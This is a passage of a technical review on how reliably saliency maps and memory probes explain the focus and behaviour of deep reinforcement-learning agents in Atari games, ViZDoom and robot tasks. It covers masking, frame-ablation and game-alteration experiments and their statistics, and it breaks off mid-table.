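The term in square brackets penalises any change in the agent's policy π or value estimate *v*. The last term rewards hiding pixels, and β sets the strength of this reward. The mask network reuses the agent's image layers with their weights fixed, so only the layers that draw the mask are trained. Shi and colleagues trained it on 10,000 recorded 64-step episodes from each PPO agent.

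The mask keeps as little as possible, so it can drop one of two duplicate cues, such as the ball and the computer's paddle in Pong, even if the agent uses both.

In a driving game, the masks marked cars most strongly in the two newest frames and more faintly in the older ones. Shi and colleagues warn that the faint frames may still matter, since brightness is relative and depends on β. To check the masks, they had the agents play with only the marked pixels. Averaged over seven episodes, the agents scored at least as well as with the full image, which is good evidence that the marked pixels are enough.

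They also trained new policies on only the pixels that different methods had marked, with five training runs for each:

| Game | Learned mask | SARFA | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,903 | 2,369 | 1,741 | 819 |
| Seaquest | 2,517 | 2,085 | 1,830 | 836 |

The learned mask did best in both games. But these scores come from new policies that learned to play from the marked pixels, so they measure how useful the pixels are for playing the game, not how much the original agent relied on them.

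### Hiding objects in some of the frames

Shi and colleagues then tested how much the agent's play depends on each frame in the stack, where frame 4 is the newest. They blacked out parts of chosen frames, including the relevant objects, and let the unchanged agent play.

| Frames altered | Effect on the agent's score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 alone | No obvious drop |
| 4 alone | Larger drop than for any single older frame |
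| 3 and 4 | Obvious drop |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Drop, but no collapse |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Near collapse |
| All four | Near collapse |

Altering any one of the older frames has little effect, but altering all three lowers the score. This would be expected if the frames carry overlapping information, and testing one frame at a time would have missed it. The newest frame, frame 4, matters most. Hiding objects in frames 2, 3 and 4 lowers the score far more than hiding them in frames 1, 2 and 3, although both leave one frame intact.

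Part of the damage could have occurred because the altered frames looked unlike any the agents saw in training. Shi and colleagues argue that losing the background wasn't the cause, because the agents had played well with only the pixels that the mask kept. But an object that is present in one frame and missing from the next could still have had an effect.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues tested whether an agent with recurrent memory still needs a frame stack. They trained four recurrent agents, which received the last one, two, three or four frames, and one agent without recurrence, with five runs each. The recurrent agent with a single frame did badly, and scores rose with each added frame. Removing the recurrence lowered scores only slightly. They conclude that recurrent memory alone is generally not enough for agents that play from images.

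Agents don't always need several frames at once. The LSTM agents of Hausknecht and Stone and the Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues played well with one frame at a time. Whether a recurrent network learns to store a ball's speed seems to depend on the algorithm, the network and the length of training. George (2021), in *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, found that a recurrent agent learned Enduro faster with a frame stack, which suggests that the stack may partly replace the need to learn to store speed.

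### What "causal" means here

Granger's idea is about prediction. Applied to an agent, it becomes the claim that the network's outputs would be different without certain pixels. Shi and colleagues describe their masks as causal interpretations in this sense, and they call it contentious to treat saliency maps as merely exploratory.

A mask changes the agent's input without changing the game. It can show that blacking out a ball changes the agent's action, but not what the agent would have done if the ball had come from somewhere else. The discounted sum has the same limit, because it adds up mismatches over recorded episodes during training, and a different action at one step doesn't affect the frames that follow.

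To test whether a Pong agent relies on earlier frames or memory, one could change the ball's earlier path while keeping the last frame the same. The ball would reach the same point once from above and once from below, with both paddles in the same places. Any difference in the agent's action would then have to come from the earlier frames or the memory.

### Memory in a first-person game

Memory matters more when the agent sees only part of the world. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) studies an A2C agent in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. The agent sees a 90-degree view of a maze and has to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere in that order. It dies if it picks up an item too early. The picture alone may not show which item comes next, so the agent needs a record of what it has collected.

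The agent's memory is a GRU whose state consists of 128 numbers between −1 and 1. DRLViz displays them as a heat map, with one row per number and one column per time step, next to a video of the game and timelines of events such as an item coming into view. Users can sort the rows, for example by how much they change in a chosen interval. Three experts, one of whom had designed the agent and helped design the tool, each explored recorded episodes for 35 minutes.

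They found several numbers that behaved like flags:

- Two numbers became active four steps before the agent picked up the health pack and stayed active while it looked for the sphere. The expert took them as a record that the agent had the health pack.
- Another became active when the health pack first came into view and stayed active until the agent had collected both it and the red armour.
- A third switched from negative to positive when the green armour came into view. The expert first read it as "has seen the green armour", but after watching other episodes decided that it responded to either armour and also recorded that the agent had collected the green one.

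The revised interpretation of the third number shows that a pattern from one episode can easily mislead. The agent went into the same dead end twice, which led one expert to conclude that its memory did not record dead ends. Neither the saliency map nor the memory visibly responded to the sphere when the agent came across it too early, but both did once the sphere was the next item.

Jaunet and colleagues describe these findings as hypotheses. A number that tracks the health pack may not affect the agent's actions, because the layer that chooses the action may not use it. Resetting the two health-pack numbers mid-game would test this. If the agent relied on them, it might stop heading for the sphere and look for a health pack again.

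The researchers did change the memory in one test, with another agent in an easier task where it only had to collect health packs to survive. They set the less active half of this agent's 512 memory numbers to zero. Over 100 episodes, it survived 494 steps on average instead of 504 and collected 37.9 health packs instead of 37.6, so it evidently didn't need those 256 numbers. This doesn't show that it needed the other half, because the two halves may hold much of the same information. The test also didn't involve the flags from the four-item game.

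### Transformers and vision-language agents

A transformer agent stores a representation of each past step and computes attention weights over them, so it seems easy to tell which steps it uses. George plotted these weights for Atari agents with about 100 stored steps. In Pong, the peaks in one design moved back one step at each new step, so they stayed on the same past moment. George had expected this for events such as a bounce off the wall. In another design, the peaks kept a constant distance from the current frame whatever happened in the game, and George suspected that this agent had overfitted.

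The weights show where the agent's attention goes, but George did not remove the marked steps to see whether play changed. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports that a transformer agent's memories hold the results of additional computation as well as a record of the original experience. An agent could therefore depend on a stored step without depending on what was visible at that step.

The clearest recent tests come from simulated robots and navigation. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) studies robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers kept the instruction, the current image and the robot's position fixed and changed only the video of the past. In one task, the robot had to remember which cover hid a red block. It chose the wrong cover when they masked the part of the video showing the block being covered,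 but its output did not change when they masked an irrelevant part. Unlike the 1 per cent test, this experiment includes a comparison showing that the robot was not simply sensitive to any change in its history.

Other studies vary how much history an agent receives. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents explored images of handwritten digits through a small window. They needed fewer steps when they could look back at more of their past views, especially when they had to keep track of several digits.

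*HumanCLAW* (2026) tested a vision-language agent that controls a simulated body. Without a written history of its past steps, the agent completed 11 per cent of its navigation tasks and none of the tasks that involved interacting with objects. Giving it a few past images made little difference, but giving it too many lowered its performance.

*MOON* (2026) suggests one reason. It tests four navigation agents from the same position in a simulator, each with and without past images. While the agents were on the right route, past images raised success rates by 8.8 to 27.4 percentage points, even when the newest was 11 steps old. After a wrong turn, these old images could lower the success rate.

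## Testing whether a change in the map is a change in reliance

Suppose the saliency map of a Pong agent marks the ball in one frame and the computer's paddle half a second later. A viewer might conclude that the agent has switched from the ball to the paddle, and that moving the paddle would now spoil its next shot. That conclusion takes three steps:

1. The map changed, so the network's output now depends on different pixels.
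2. The output depends on different pixels, so the agent now uses a different object.
3. The agent uses that object, so it will play differently if the object changes.

A map can change even though the agent relies on the same pixels as before, for instance because the map was computed for a different action or drawn with a new colour scale. Conversely, if the network can use either the ball or the paddle, maps made by hiding one object at a time may not show a real switch between them.

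A viewer who infers from bright pixels that the agent relies on an object usually also assumes what the agent uses it for. One agent could use the computer's paddle to decide where to aim, while another could use the paddle's height to tell where the ball is. The map would be bright at the paddle in both cases, but the two agents would react differently if the paddle stopped following the ball.

An object can affect the network's output without affecting play. Yang and colleagues' Enduro agent shifted its focus to the scoreboard with 13 cars left to overtake, but drove as before. A change in the policy's scores may also leave the same action with the highest score, and an agent that makes 15 decisions a second can often correct a bad one almost immediately.

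### Forty-six claims, three experiments

Researchers rarely checked these steps in the early studies. Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims in 11 of them. In 40 of these claims, researchers explained what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did, not just where it focused. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence, and none of the 30 claims based on gradients or attention modules did.

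Two of the three experiments come from Annasamy and Sycara, who inverted the formation of ships in Space Invaders and also tested an agent in Ms. Pac-Man. Their maps suggested that the Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside a path it had taken in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves. The third experiment used Seaquest, where the player's submarine has to surface for air. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that their agent had not learned this, so they let it play several more games and found that it mostly died by suffocation. That supports their explanation, but they only observed ordinary play and did not change anything to test it.

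Some of the claims would be hard to test. Zahavy and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no obvious experiment could disprove such a claim. A testable version might be that the agent shoots at a diver as often as at an enemy in the same position.

They propose a template for such claims:

{objects} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}.

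In Breakout, a claim of this form would be that bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, resulting in moves that send the ball towards it. A researcher could be wrong about any of the three parts, and the last is a prediction about how the agent will play.

A claim about a shift in focus also needs to include when the shift happens. For example, the opponent's paddle might become salient when the ball approaches, which could be interpreted as the agent having learned to judge the ball's height from the paddle. If this is right, moving the paddle will change the agent's play at those moments but not at others. A test at a single moment can show that the agent relies on the paddle, but not that its reliance has changed.

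### Three ways to alter a game

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of alteration by what changes along with the pixels. The examples from Pong are added here.

| Kind | Changes the game's state? | Changes the concept being tested? | Example in Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | No | No | Blurring the ball on the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | No | Turning the whole court upside down, to test whether the agent tracks the ball's height relative to its paddle |
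| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Moving the ball to test the effect of its height, but moving it so far that the agent can no longer reach it |

Blurring the ball is a distortion because it changes only the image, and the game continues with the ball in its old place. Nearly all saliency methods work this way. Causality researchers call an alteration "fat-hand" if it changes more than intended. For example, if an alteration puts the ball out of reach and the agent moves differently, the cause could be the ball's height or the fact that the point is lost.

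Whether an alteration is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. Shifting all the bricks in Breakout keeps the tunnel intact, so it is suitable for testing a claim about tunnels. But it also changes the distance between the tunnel and the ball, which would spoil a test of whether that distance matters.

### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure throughout an episode. Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward, or, because the game always runs the same way, it might use each score to look up the next move in a memorised route.

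They tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They followed 50 samples for 1,000 steps and recorded the reward and the saliency of the display. The agents did worse under all four manipulations, though by different amounts, usually because they died early. The saliency of the display still followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game.

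To put a number on this, they subtracted the unaltered run from each altered one, step by step, and correlated the difference in reward with the difference in saliency:

| Manipulation | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed number | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

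The paper's main text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant, but the p-values in its appendix show that only the correlation for the fixed number (p = 0.20) is insignificant. The correlations still give the maps little support, because even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. The p-values are also smaller than they should be, because successive steps are far from independent. Early deaths may also have inflated the correlations. After an early death, the reward stays at its last value and the saliency counts as zero, so both fall behind the unaltered run together.

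Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour. But in the experiment, the agents played worse when only the displayed number was wrong, which confirms that they relied on the display, as the maps had indicated. The maps could not show how the agents used the number or how much harm a wrong one would do.

A saliency map can stay the same even when the agent's behaviour changes completely. Suppose an agent goes left when the display reads 40 and right when it reads 41. In both cases, the chosen action has a score of 2, which falls to 1 when the display is painted over. The object formula therefore gives the display a saliency of 1 both times, even though showing 41 instead of 40 would send the agent the wrong way.

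A score that counts down never occurs in normal play, so some of the loss in that condition may come from the unfamiliar picture. This is less of a concern with a fixed number between 0 and 200, since each such screen looks ordinary on its own.

### Enemies near and far

The other Amidar experiment tests the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Atrey and colleagues first measured saliency in normal play, then moved salient enemies closer to the player and farther away and measured it again. A negative correlation between distance and saliency means that nearer enemies are more salient.

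| Enemy | Object maps, normal play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, normal play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 (probably −0.030) | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The value of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint. The paper gives it a p-value of 0.35. With 1,000 frames, a correlation of −0.030 would have that p-value, but −0.298 would not.

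In normal play, Enemy 4's correlation of −0.275 in the object maps is weak but clearly significant. When the researchers moved the enemy themselves, the correlation shrank to −0.028 and was no longer significant (p = 0.75). The printed figures imply that this second test had only about 130 observations, which is enough to make a correlation as strong as −0.275 unlikely but not to rule out one of −0.15.

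Some other factor in normal play may therefore make this enemy both close to the player and salient. For instance, the enemy might usually meet the player in one corner of the maze, and the network might respond strongly to anything in that corner. Distance and saliency would then be correlated until someone put the enemy next to the player elsewhere. The brick-shifting test in Breakout also suggested that saliency depends on screen location.

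The blur maps are stronger evidence for the same point. In normal play, all five enemies were more salient when they were closer, with correlations from −0.191 to −0.320, all highly significant. Someone watching the maps could have seen this real, if weak, pattern, but would have been wrong to take distance as its cause. Atrey and colleagues instead treat these results as further support for a lack of correlation. Once the researchers moved the enemies, only enemy 1 still had a significant correlation, and one such result in ten tests could be chance.

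This experiment measured only saliency. Part of the original claim is that the agent avoids nearby enemies, but nobody checked whether it turned away from an enemy placed in its path. The agent might turn away even if the enemy's saliency were the same at every distance.

### When the right answer is known

The best evidence for the maps comes from an experiment by Greydanus and colleagues, who added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of every frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. One of the pixels lit up to show the move to which an expert agent gave the highest probability. The researchers then trained new agents to imitate the expert, which the agents could do just by copying the hint. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels had random values, so they had to use the game itself.

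After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. The control agents also had hint pixels on the screen, so the difference in the maps must reflect what the networks had learned and not just the presence of bright dots.

The experiment shows that a blur map can expose an agent that succeeds for the wrong reason. But this was an easy case, because the hint was always in the same place and gave the answer outright, and the researchers knew where to look. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), which argues for testing explanation methods on a system whose workings are fully known, notes that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case. They did not check their accounts of aiming and tunnelling in this way. They could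 also have scrambled the hints during play. If the agents trained on useful hints had then failed, the maps would have predicted a change in behaviour as well as a difference in training.

Greydanus and colleagues also asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy, first after an ordinary video and then after the same video with saliency maps:

| Answer | Video only | With saliency maps |
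|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| The agent with useful hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

Without the maps, about two thirds of participants thought the agent with useful hints mainly watched the ball. With the maps, the same share named the hint pixels. Others still chose the ball, perhaps because the maps marked both the ball and the hints in some frames.

The maps evidently helped, but 13 of the 31 still did not pick the right agent. All the students saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same clips twice. A comparison group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown whether it did.

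### Are the maps being judged by the wrong standard?

Shi and colleagues reject the conclusion that saliency maps are only an exploratory tool. They object that Atrey and colleagues' method does not work for recurrent agents, and that it judges maps by their agreement with human inspection, when attribution should find the regions the model relies on.

The objection about recurrent agents is too broad. Atrey and colleagues share the concern about repeated tests, but they expect other parts of the method to work for these agents. A researcher could save the game together with the network's memory and restore both before each alteration, so that no test affects the next. The objection also does not apply to their results, because the agents they tested had no memory.

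The objection about human standards is stronger. Suppose a network responds to a gap in the bricks only at the far left of the screen. A map that fades when the gap moves right then accurately describes the network. The brick-shifting test would refute the viewer's idea that the agent recognises tunnels, without showing any error in the map. The same applies to the enemies in Amidar, where the expected pattern came from people watching the videos.

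However, Atrey and colleagues set out to test the viewer's idea. They accept that an agent may divide up the screen differently from a person, and they fault the explanations that researchers base on the maps. The objection also doesn't apply to the score experiment, because that experiment compares saliency with the reward the agent went on to collect. Shi and colleagues therefore defend the maps well as descriptions of a network, but they don't justify explaining behaviour from maps alone.

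Their own work is closer to what their opponents recommend than the argument suggests. They let agents play while seeing only the marked pixels, and they blacked out objects in some frames. Both are tests of behaviour, although Atrey and colleagues would call them distortions.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the criticism. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of saliency maps in this field. Beylier and colleagues say the maps have mainly been used for exploration.

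### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is a harder test than the hint pixels because two naturally occurring cues, the height of the ball and the height of the computer's paddle, carry almost the same information. Delfosse and colleagues found that the two heights were closely correlated in games played by a random agent. The correlation may be lower in skilled play, since an agent can only win a point by getting the ball past that paddle.

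They noticed the problem in an agent whose decisions a person can read. The agent receives a list of objects, computes relations such as the vertical distance between two of them, and chooses an action using a decision tree, a series of simple comparisons. In the Pong position they show, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers suggest that the paddle was the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

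This explanation comes from the decision tree and may not hold for networks that play from images. For those networks, the evidence is that play collapsed when the opponent became invisible. Decision-tree agents trained without any information about the opponent averaged 17.5 points in the normal game, compared with 17.2 for those that had it.

The maps of the image-based agents therefore correctly marked the opponent's paddle, along with the ball and the agent's own paddle. Viewers were mistaken when they saw three sensible objects and assumed that the agent used each of them sensibly.

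Blüml and colleagues tested many more agents on a variant called LazyEnemy, in which the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. Their software detects this by reading the ball's horizontal speed from the console's memory, and holds the opponent still by overwriting its vertical position with the previous value. The game draws the resulting screen itself, and the ball and the agent's paddle work as usual. Human players did better against this opponent than against the normal one.

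The table gives the average of the middle half of 30 games. M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 are variants of DQN, and IMPALA is an actor-critic method designed for training on many machines at once.

| Agent | Normal opponent | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

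Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's small drop is within measurement uncertainty, so an agent trained against a ball-tracking opponent does not have to depend on it this way.

The opponent stands still only while the ball approaches the agent, which makes this experiment unusually relevant to changes in reliance. The collapse shows that the five agents rely on the opponent's paddle in that part of the rally, but not whether they rely on it less at other times.

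A similar opponent appears in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, but there the agents trained against it from the start. This opponent tracked the ball only when the ball was coming towards it. The baseline agent never got above 15 points in 10,000 rounds of training, while agents facing an opponent that always tracked the ball often reached 21 after about 6,000. One would expect this if the paddle's position helps an agent learn, but one opponent may also be harder to beat than the other.

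It is still unclear how the five agents in LazyEnemy used the opponent's paddle. They might have judged the ball's height from the paddle alone, or combined the positions of the paddle and the ball and made mistakes when the two didn't match. They might also have failed only because they had rarely seen the ball and the opponent at such different heights. Blüml and colleagues accept that a drop in score can reflect poor adaptation, which is why they chose variants that people find easy. But a game that is easier for people can still be unfamiliar to a network. In Boxing, their PPO agent fell from 99 points to −1 when they coloured its boxer red, even though this didn't change any positions or rules.

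Neither group reports altering the ball separately, and that is what it would take to distinguish these explanations. One could save a game of Pong with the ball approaching the agent, shift the recent path of the ball, the opponent or both upwards by 20 pixels, and measure how much higher the agent's paddle ends up. The expected results in pixels are:

| What moves up by 20 pixels | Agent uses only the ball | Agent uses only the opponent | Agent averages the two |
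|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Opponent | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 20 |

An agent that merely fails on unfamiliar screens would play normally when both move together and erratically when only one does. Repeating the test from a moment when the ball is heading towards the opponent would show whether the agent's reliance changes during a rally. If it does, the results would fall in a different column, regardless of what the saliency map showed at the two moments.

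## How stable focus is across episodes, training runs and games

Most descriptions of an agent's focus come from one agent in a handful of games. If a Pong agent focuses on its paddle while the ball approaches, there are four different ways to ask whether the pattern is stable:

- Episodes: does the same trained agent do it in its next game?
- Seeds: does it appear again if someone repeats the training with different random numbers?
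- Algorithms and settings: does a DQN agent do it as well as a PPO agent, or a PPO agent with a different discount factor?
- Games: does anything similar happen in Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man?

Results for one of these say little about the others, and a careless design mixes them up. Suppose a researcher measures the ball's share of the saliency in several agents that differ only in seed, using *n* episodes from each. The variance between the agents' averages is then

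σ²(seed) + σ²(episode)/*n*.

If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points between seeds and 10 between one agent's episodes, the standard deviation between agents will appear to be about 11 points when each is observed for one episode. Averaging over 25 episodes per agent reduces this to 5.4, close to the true value of 5.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates differences between seeds from random variation between evaluations for test scores in a grid world. The random variation accounted for 16 per cent of the variance between seeds in agents with an LSTM and 37 per cent in agents without memory. Research on Atari scores often reports the two combined. For example, Nikulin and colleagues give a Space Invaders score of 9,359 ± 13,230 for their Sparse network, which pools 8,192 games from each of five agents. This figure doesn't show whether some agents were much better than others or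 whether every agent had good and bad games.

### One agent in different episodes

No published study appears to have directly measured how the rise and fall of an object's saliency differs between episodes played by the same trained agent, so the available evidence is indirect.

The closest evidence on stability across episodes is the Breakout comparison by Beylier and colleagues, in which fixed frames and frames from the agents' own play gave similar final saliency profiles. If the average profile depended heavily on which episodes an agent played, the results would probably have differed more. But each profile averages over many inputs, and the published curves also average over agents, so an object's saliency could follow a different course in every episode and still have the same average.

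Other papers plot saliency over time without comparing episodes. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) adds up the relevance in each row of pixels in Breakout and plots the totals over a game, with the ball's path appearing as a zigzag. It uses these plots to compare three stages of training. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025) plots the importance of each input over 50 episodes of a pole-balancing task, but the agent was apparently still learning, so the plot doesn't separate changes in the agent's weights from differences between episodes.

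For the Doom agent that Jaunet and colleagues studied, the blue sphere became salient only once it was the next item to collect. If the agent comes across the sphere before then in one episode but not in another, the sphere's average saliency will probably differ between the two, even though the network is the same.

A direct measurement would need to compare similar moments, since frame 300 may show a serve in one game and a long rally in another. In Pong, one could record the ball's saliency from each time the opponent hits the ball until it reaches the agent, and compare these curves across 50 episodes. The episodes also have to differ, because in a fully deterministic game, an agent that always takes its highest-scoring action plays the same game every time, and its focus would look perfectly stable for that reason alone.

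### Agents that differ only in seed

The best-known figure for seeds comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained PPO agents on Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest, with five seeds per game. The seed affected both the network and the game, so the five agents for each game started from different weights and learned from different experiences.

All five agents then received the same 100 frames per game. Comparing the five maps of each frame in pairs gave ten correlations per frame and 6,000 across the six games, with a mean of 0.924. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign of high consistency and used the average of the five maps in the rest of their analysis.

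Every agent saw identical frames, so the figure measures how similarly the networks respond to the same input. It doesn't measure variation between episodes or show that the agents would focus on the same things in their own games, where they might get into different situations.

Two agents can also differ on which object matters most and still have saliency maps with a correlation close to 0.924. Suppose both agents mark only the ball and the paddle, each 50 pixels in size. If one gives 60 per cent of its saliency to the ball and 40 per cent to the paddle, and the other does the reverse, their maps have a correlation of 0.92, because both leave nearly the whole frame blank.

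Guo and colleagues don't report how strongly the maps of untrained networks correlate with one another, which would be a useful comparison because these networks already respond to conspicuous parts of the image. They also don't give the correlation between seeds for each game. A mean of 0.924 could come from five games at 0.95 and one at 0.79.

How much seeds matter can also depend on the network. For each of their networks with attention modules, Nikulin and colleagues compared the maps of five agents per game with human eye movements on recorded games. They scored each map by rescaling it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and averaging its values at the points where people looked, so chance would give a score of 0.

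| Network | Breakout | Enduro | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 1.59 ± 0.07 | 1.66 ± 0.02 |
| Dense | 1.39 ± 0.55 | 0.63 ± 0.69 | −0.23 ± 0.56 |

The paper does not define the ± values, but they are presumably the spread across the five agents. If so, agents with the Dense network differed considerably in where they focused. Nikulin and colleagues suggest this network can produce a wider range of maps. The small spread for the Sparse network is weaker evidence of stability, because two maps can match human gaze equally well and still differ from each other.

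### Identical behaviour with different rankings

Two agents can also play identically and still have different attributions. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 small networks to imitate the same expert in a taxi game, changing only the seed. The input is a list of ten numbers, including the taxi's position, its fuel and the passenger's destination. Formal verification software then computed every state each network could reach and what it would do there. 82 of the networks behaved identically and were certain to complete the required five jobs.

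The researchers ranked the ten inputs for each network by the size of their gradients. Only 21 of the 82 networks had exactly the same ranking as another network. But within those 21, the four highest-ranked inputs were always fuel, the taxi's two coordinates and a marker for whether the game is over. The rankings differed in the order of fuel and the coordinates, and in the order of the less important inputs. A ranking can also change when two inputs have nearly equal gradients.

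The rankings average over all the states in the training data, but the networks behave identically only in the states they reach, so some of the disagreement may come from states that never arise in play. Similarly, the end-of-game marker presumably has the same value until the game is over, so a large gradient for it need not affect any move made during the game.

Gross and colleagues also tested whether hidden differences between networks can matter later. They took five of the networks that had played the original task identically and required them to complete more jobs. With seven jobs, the chance of finishing was 100 per cent for one network, 94 per cent for another, 18 per cent for a third and zero for the other two. The networks had evidently not learned the same thing, but Gross and colleagues did not show that the rankings predicted which ones would fail. The count of completed jobs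 also rose to values that probably never occurred in training, and the networks had no reason to agree at those values.

The taxi game shows that two agents can have similar scores, or even make identical moves, without having the same focus. It can't show how often this happens in agents that play from pixels, because it is far simpler than Atari and its networks learned by imitation.

### Dangerous and unfamiliar situations

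Guo and colleagues also tested how focus changes just before an agent loses a life. They collected 100 such frames per game, leaving out Freeway because the agents played it almost perfectly. They then checked whether the agents' maps were more or less similar to predicted human gaze in these frames than in the standard ones.

In Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite, the agents' focus differed more from the humans' just before a life was lost. In one Frostbite frame, the agent's map marked the igloo's entrance instead of the player's character, which an enemy was approaching. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' focus became more similar to the humans' before a lost life. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame, both maps marked the player and the ghost about to catch her.

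Guo and colleagues interpret low similarity as a failure to notice the right objects and high similarity as a failure to respond to them correctly. This is useful for finding cases to investigate, but the maps don't establish the cause of an error. When a ghost is right next to Ms. Pac-Man, similarity between agents and people may be high because there are few other important places to look. The gaze predictor also introduces error. Its correlation with real gaze was 0.666 in Ms. Pac-Man but only 0.447 in Montezuma's Revenge, and it learned from expert players, who may rarely get into the situations that kill an agent.

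A second set of frames came from late stages of human games, at scores higher than any agent had reached. Similarity again fell in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where new objects appear. In one frame from Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's map highlighted a familiar skull, while the human map highlighted a fire beacon the agent had never encountered. Similarity rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, where the late stages have more and faster objects but no new types.

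In Breakout, the correlation fell, but the divergence, which mainly penalises an agent for missing what people look at, hardly changed. The agents still focused on the ball and paddle, and Guo and colleagues think the unfamiliar arrangement of bricks explains the lower correlation. They call for more controlled experiments on this result and on the rise in the other two games.

### Changing the discount factor

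At the usual discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has 0.37 times the weight of an immediate one. That weight falls to 0.00003 at γ = 0.9 and rises to 0.99 at γ = 0.9999. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents with seven values of γ from 0.1 to 0.9999 and compared the agents' maps on the standard frames.

In Breakout, the maps mainly marked the ball at γ = 0.9, the number of remaining lives at 0.9999, and both at 0.99. This makes sense because the ball affects the next few rewards, while the number of lives affects how long the game can last. However, the main text identifies the marked display as the lives, while the appendix says that agents with γ above 0.9 focused on the score at the top of the screen. The lives are also displayed there, and a blurry map may not distinguish the two.

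In Seaquest, an agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 focused on an enemy approaching from the left, while agents with γ = 0.99 or 0.9999 focused on the oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen. Agents with γ = 0.9 scored 15 per cent more in Seaquest than those with the default of 0.99, and 18 per cent more in Ms. Pac-Man. Guo and colleagues suggest that a shorter horizon helps an agent focus on urgent targets, and describe the oxygen bar as a distraction.

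That explanation needs a test, because the discount factor affects everything an agent learns and could have changed both focus and score without one causing the other. The oxygen bar is also relevant to the game, since the submarine is lost when the air runs out. Hiding the bar while the γ = 0.99 agents played would show whether they did better without it.

### Four algorithms on the same games

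Beylier and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison of algorithms. They trained ten agents each with A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, which makes 40 agents per game, on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. All the agents had the same layers for processing the image and received the same inputs for their attention profiles. To test whether profiles depend on the algorithm, the researchers used a method called analysis of similarities (ANOSIM), which works as follows:

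1. Calculate the distance between the profiles of every pair of agents. With 40 agents there are 780 pairs, of which 180 share an algorithm and 600 do not.
2. Rank all the distances from smallest to largest.
3. Subtract the mean rank of the pairs that share an algorithm from the mean rank of the pairs that don't, and divide by 390, which is half the number of pairs.

The result, *R*, is 1 if every pair with the same algorithm is closer together than every pair with different algorithms. It is around 0 if the algorithm makes no difference. Beylier and colleagues found *R* = 0.80 in Pong, 0.90 in Breakout, 0.88 in Space Invaders and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man.

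To check that such values could not easily arise by chance, they shuffled the algorithm labels among the agents 99 times and recalculated *R* each time. The p-value is the number of shuffles that reach the original *R*, plus one, divided by 100. The lowest possible value is therefore 0.01, which is what they report for all four games. It means that none of the 99 shuffles separated the agents as well as the real labels did. (A figure caption gives p < 0.01, which 99 shuffles cannot produce.)

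Since *R* uses only ranks, it doesn't show how large the differences are. If all the PPO agents gave the ball 30 to 31 per cent of their saliency, all the DQN agents gave it 33 to 34 per cent, and the two groups were otherwise alike, *R* would be 1. The profiles themselves have to show whether the gap matters. In Breakout it was large:

| Algorithm | Final score (approx.) | Share of saliency on the bricks (approx.) | Effect of recolouring the bricks |
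|---|---|---|---|
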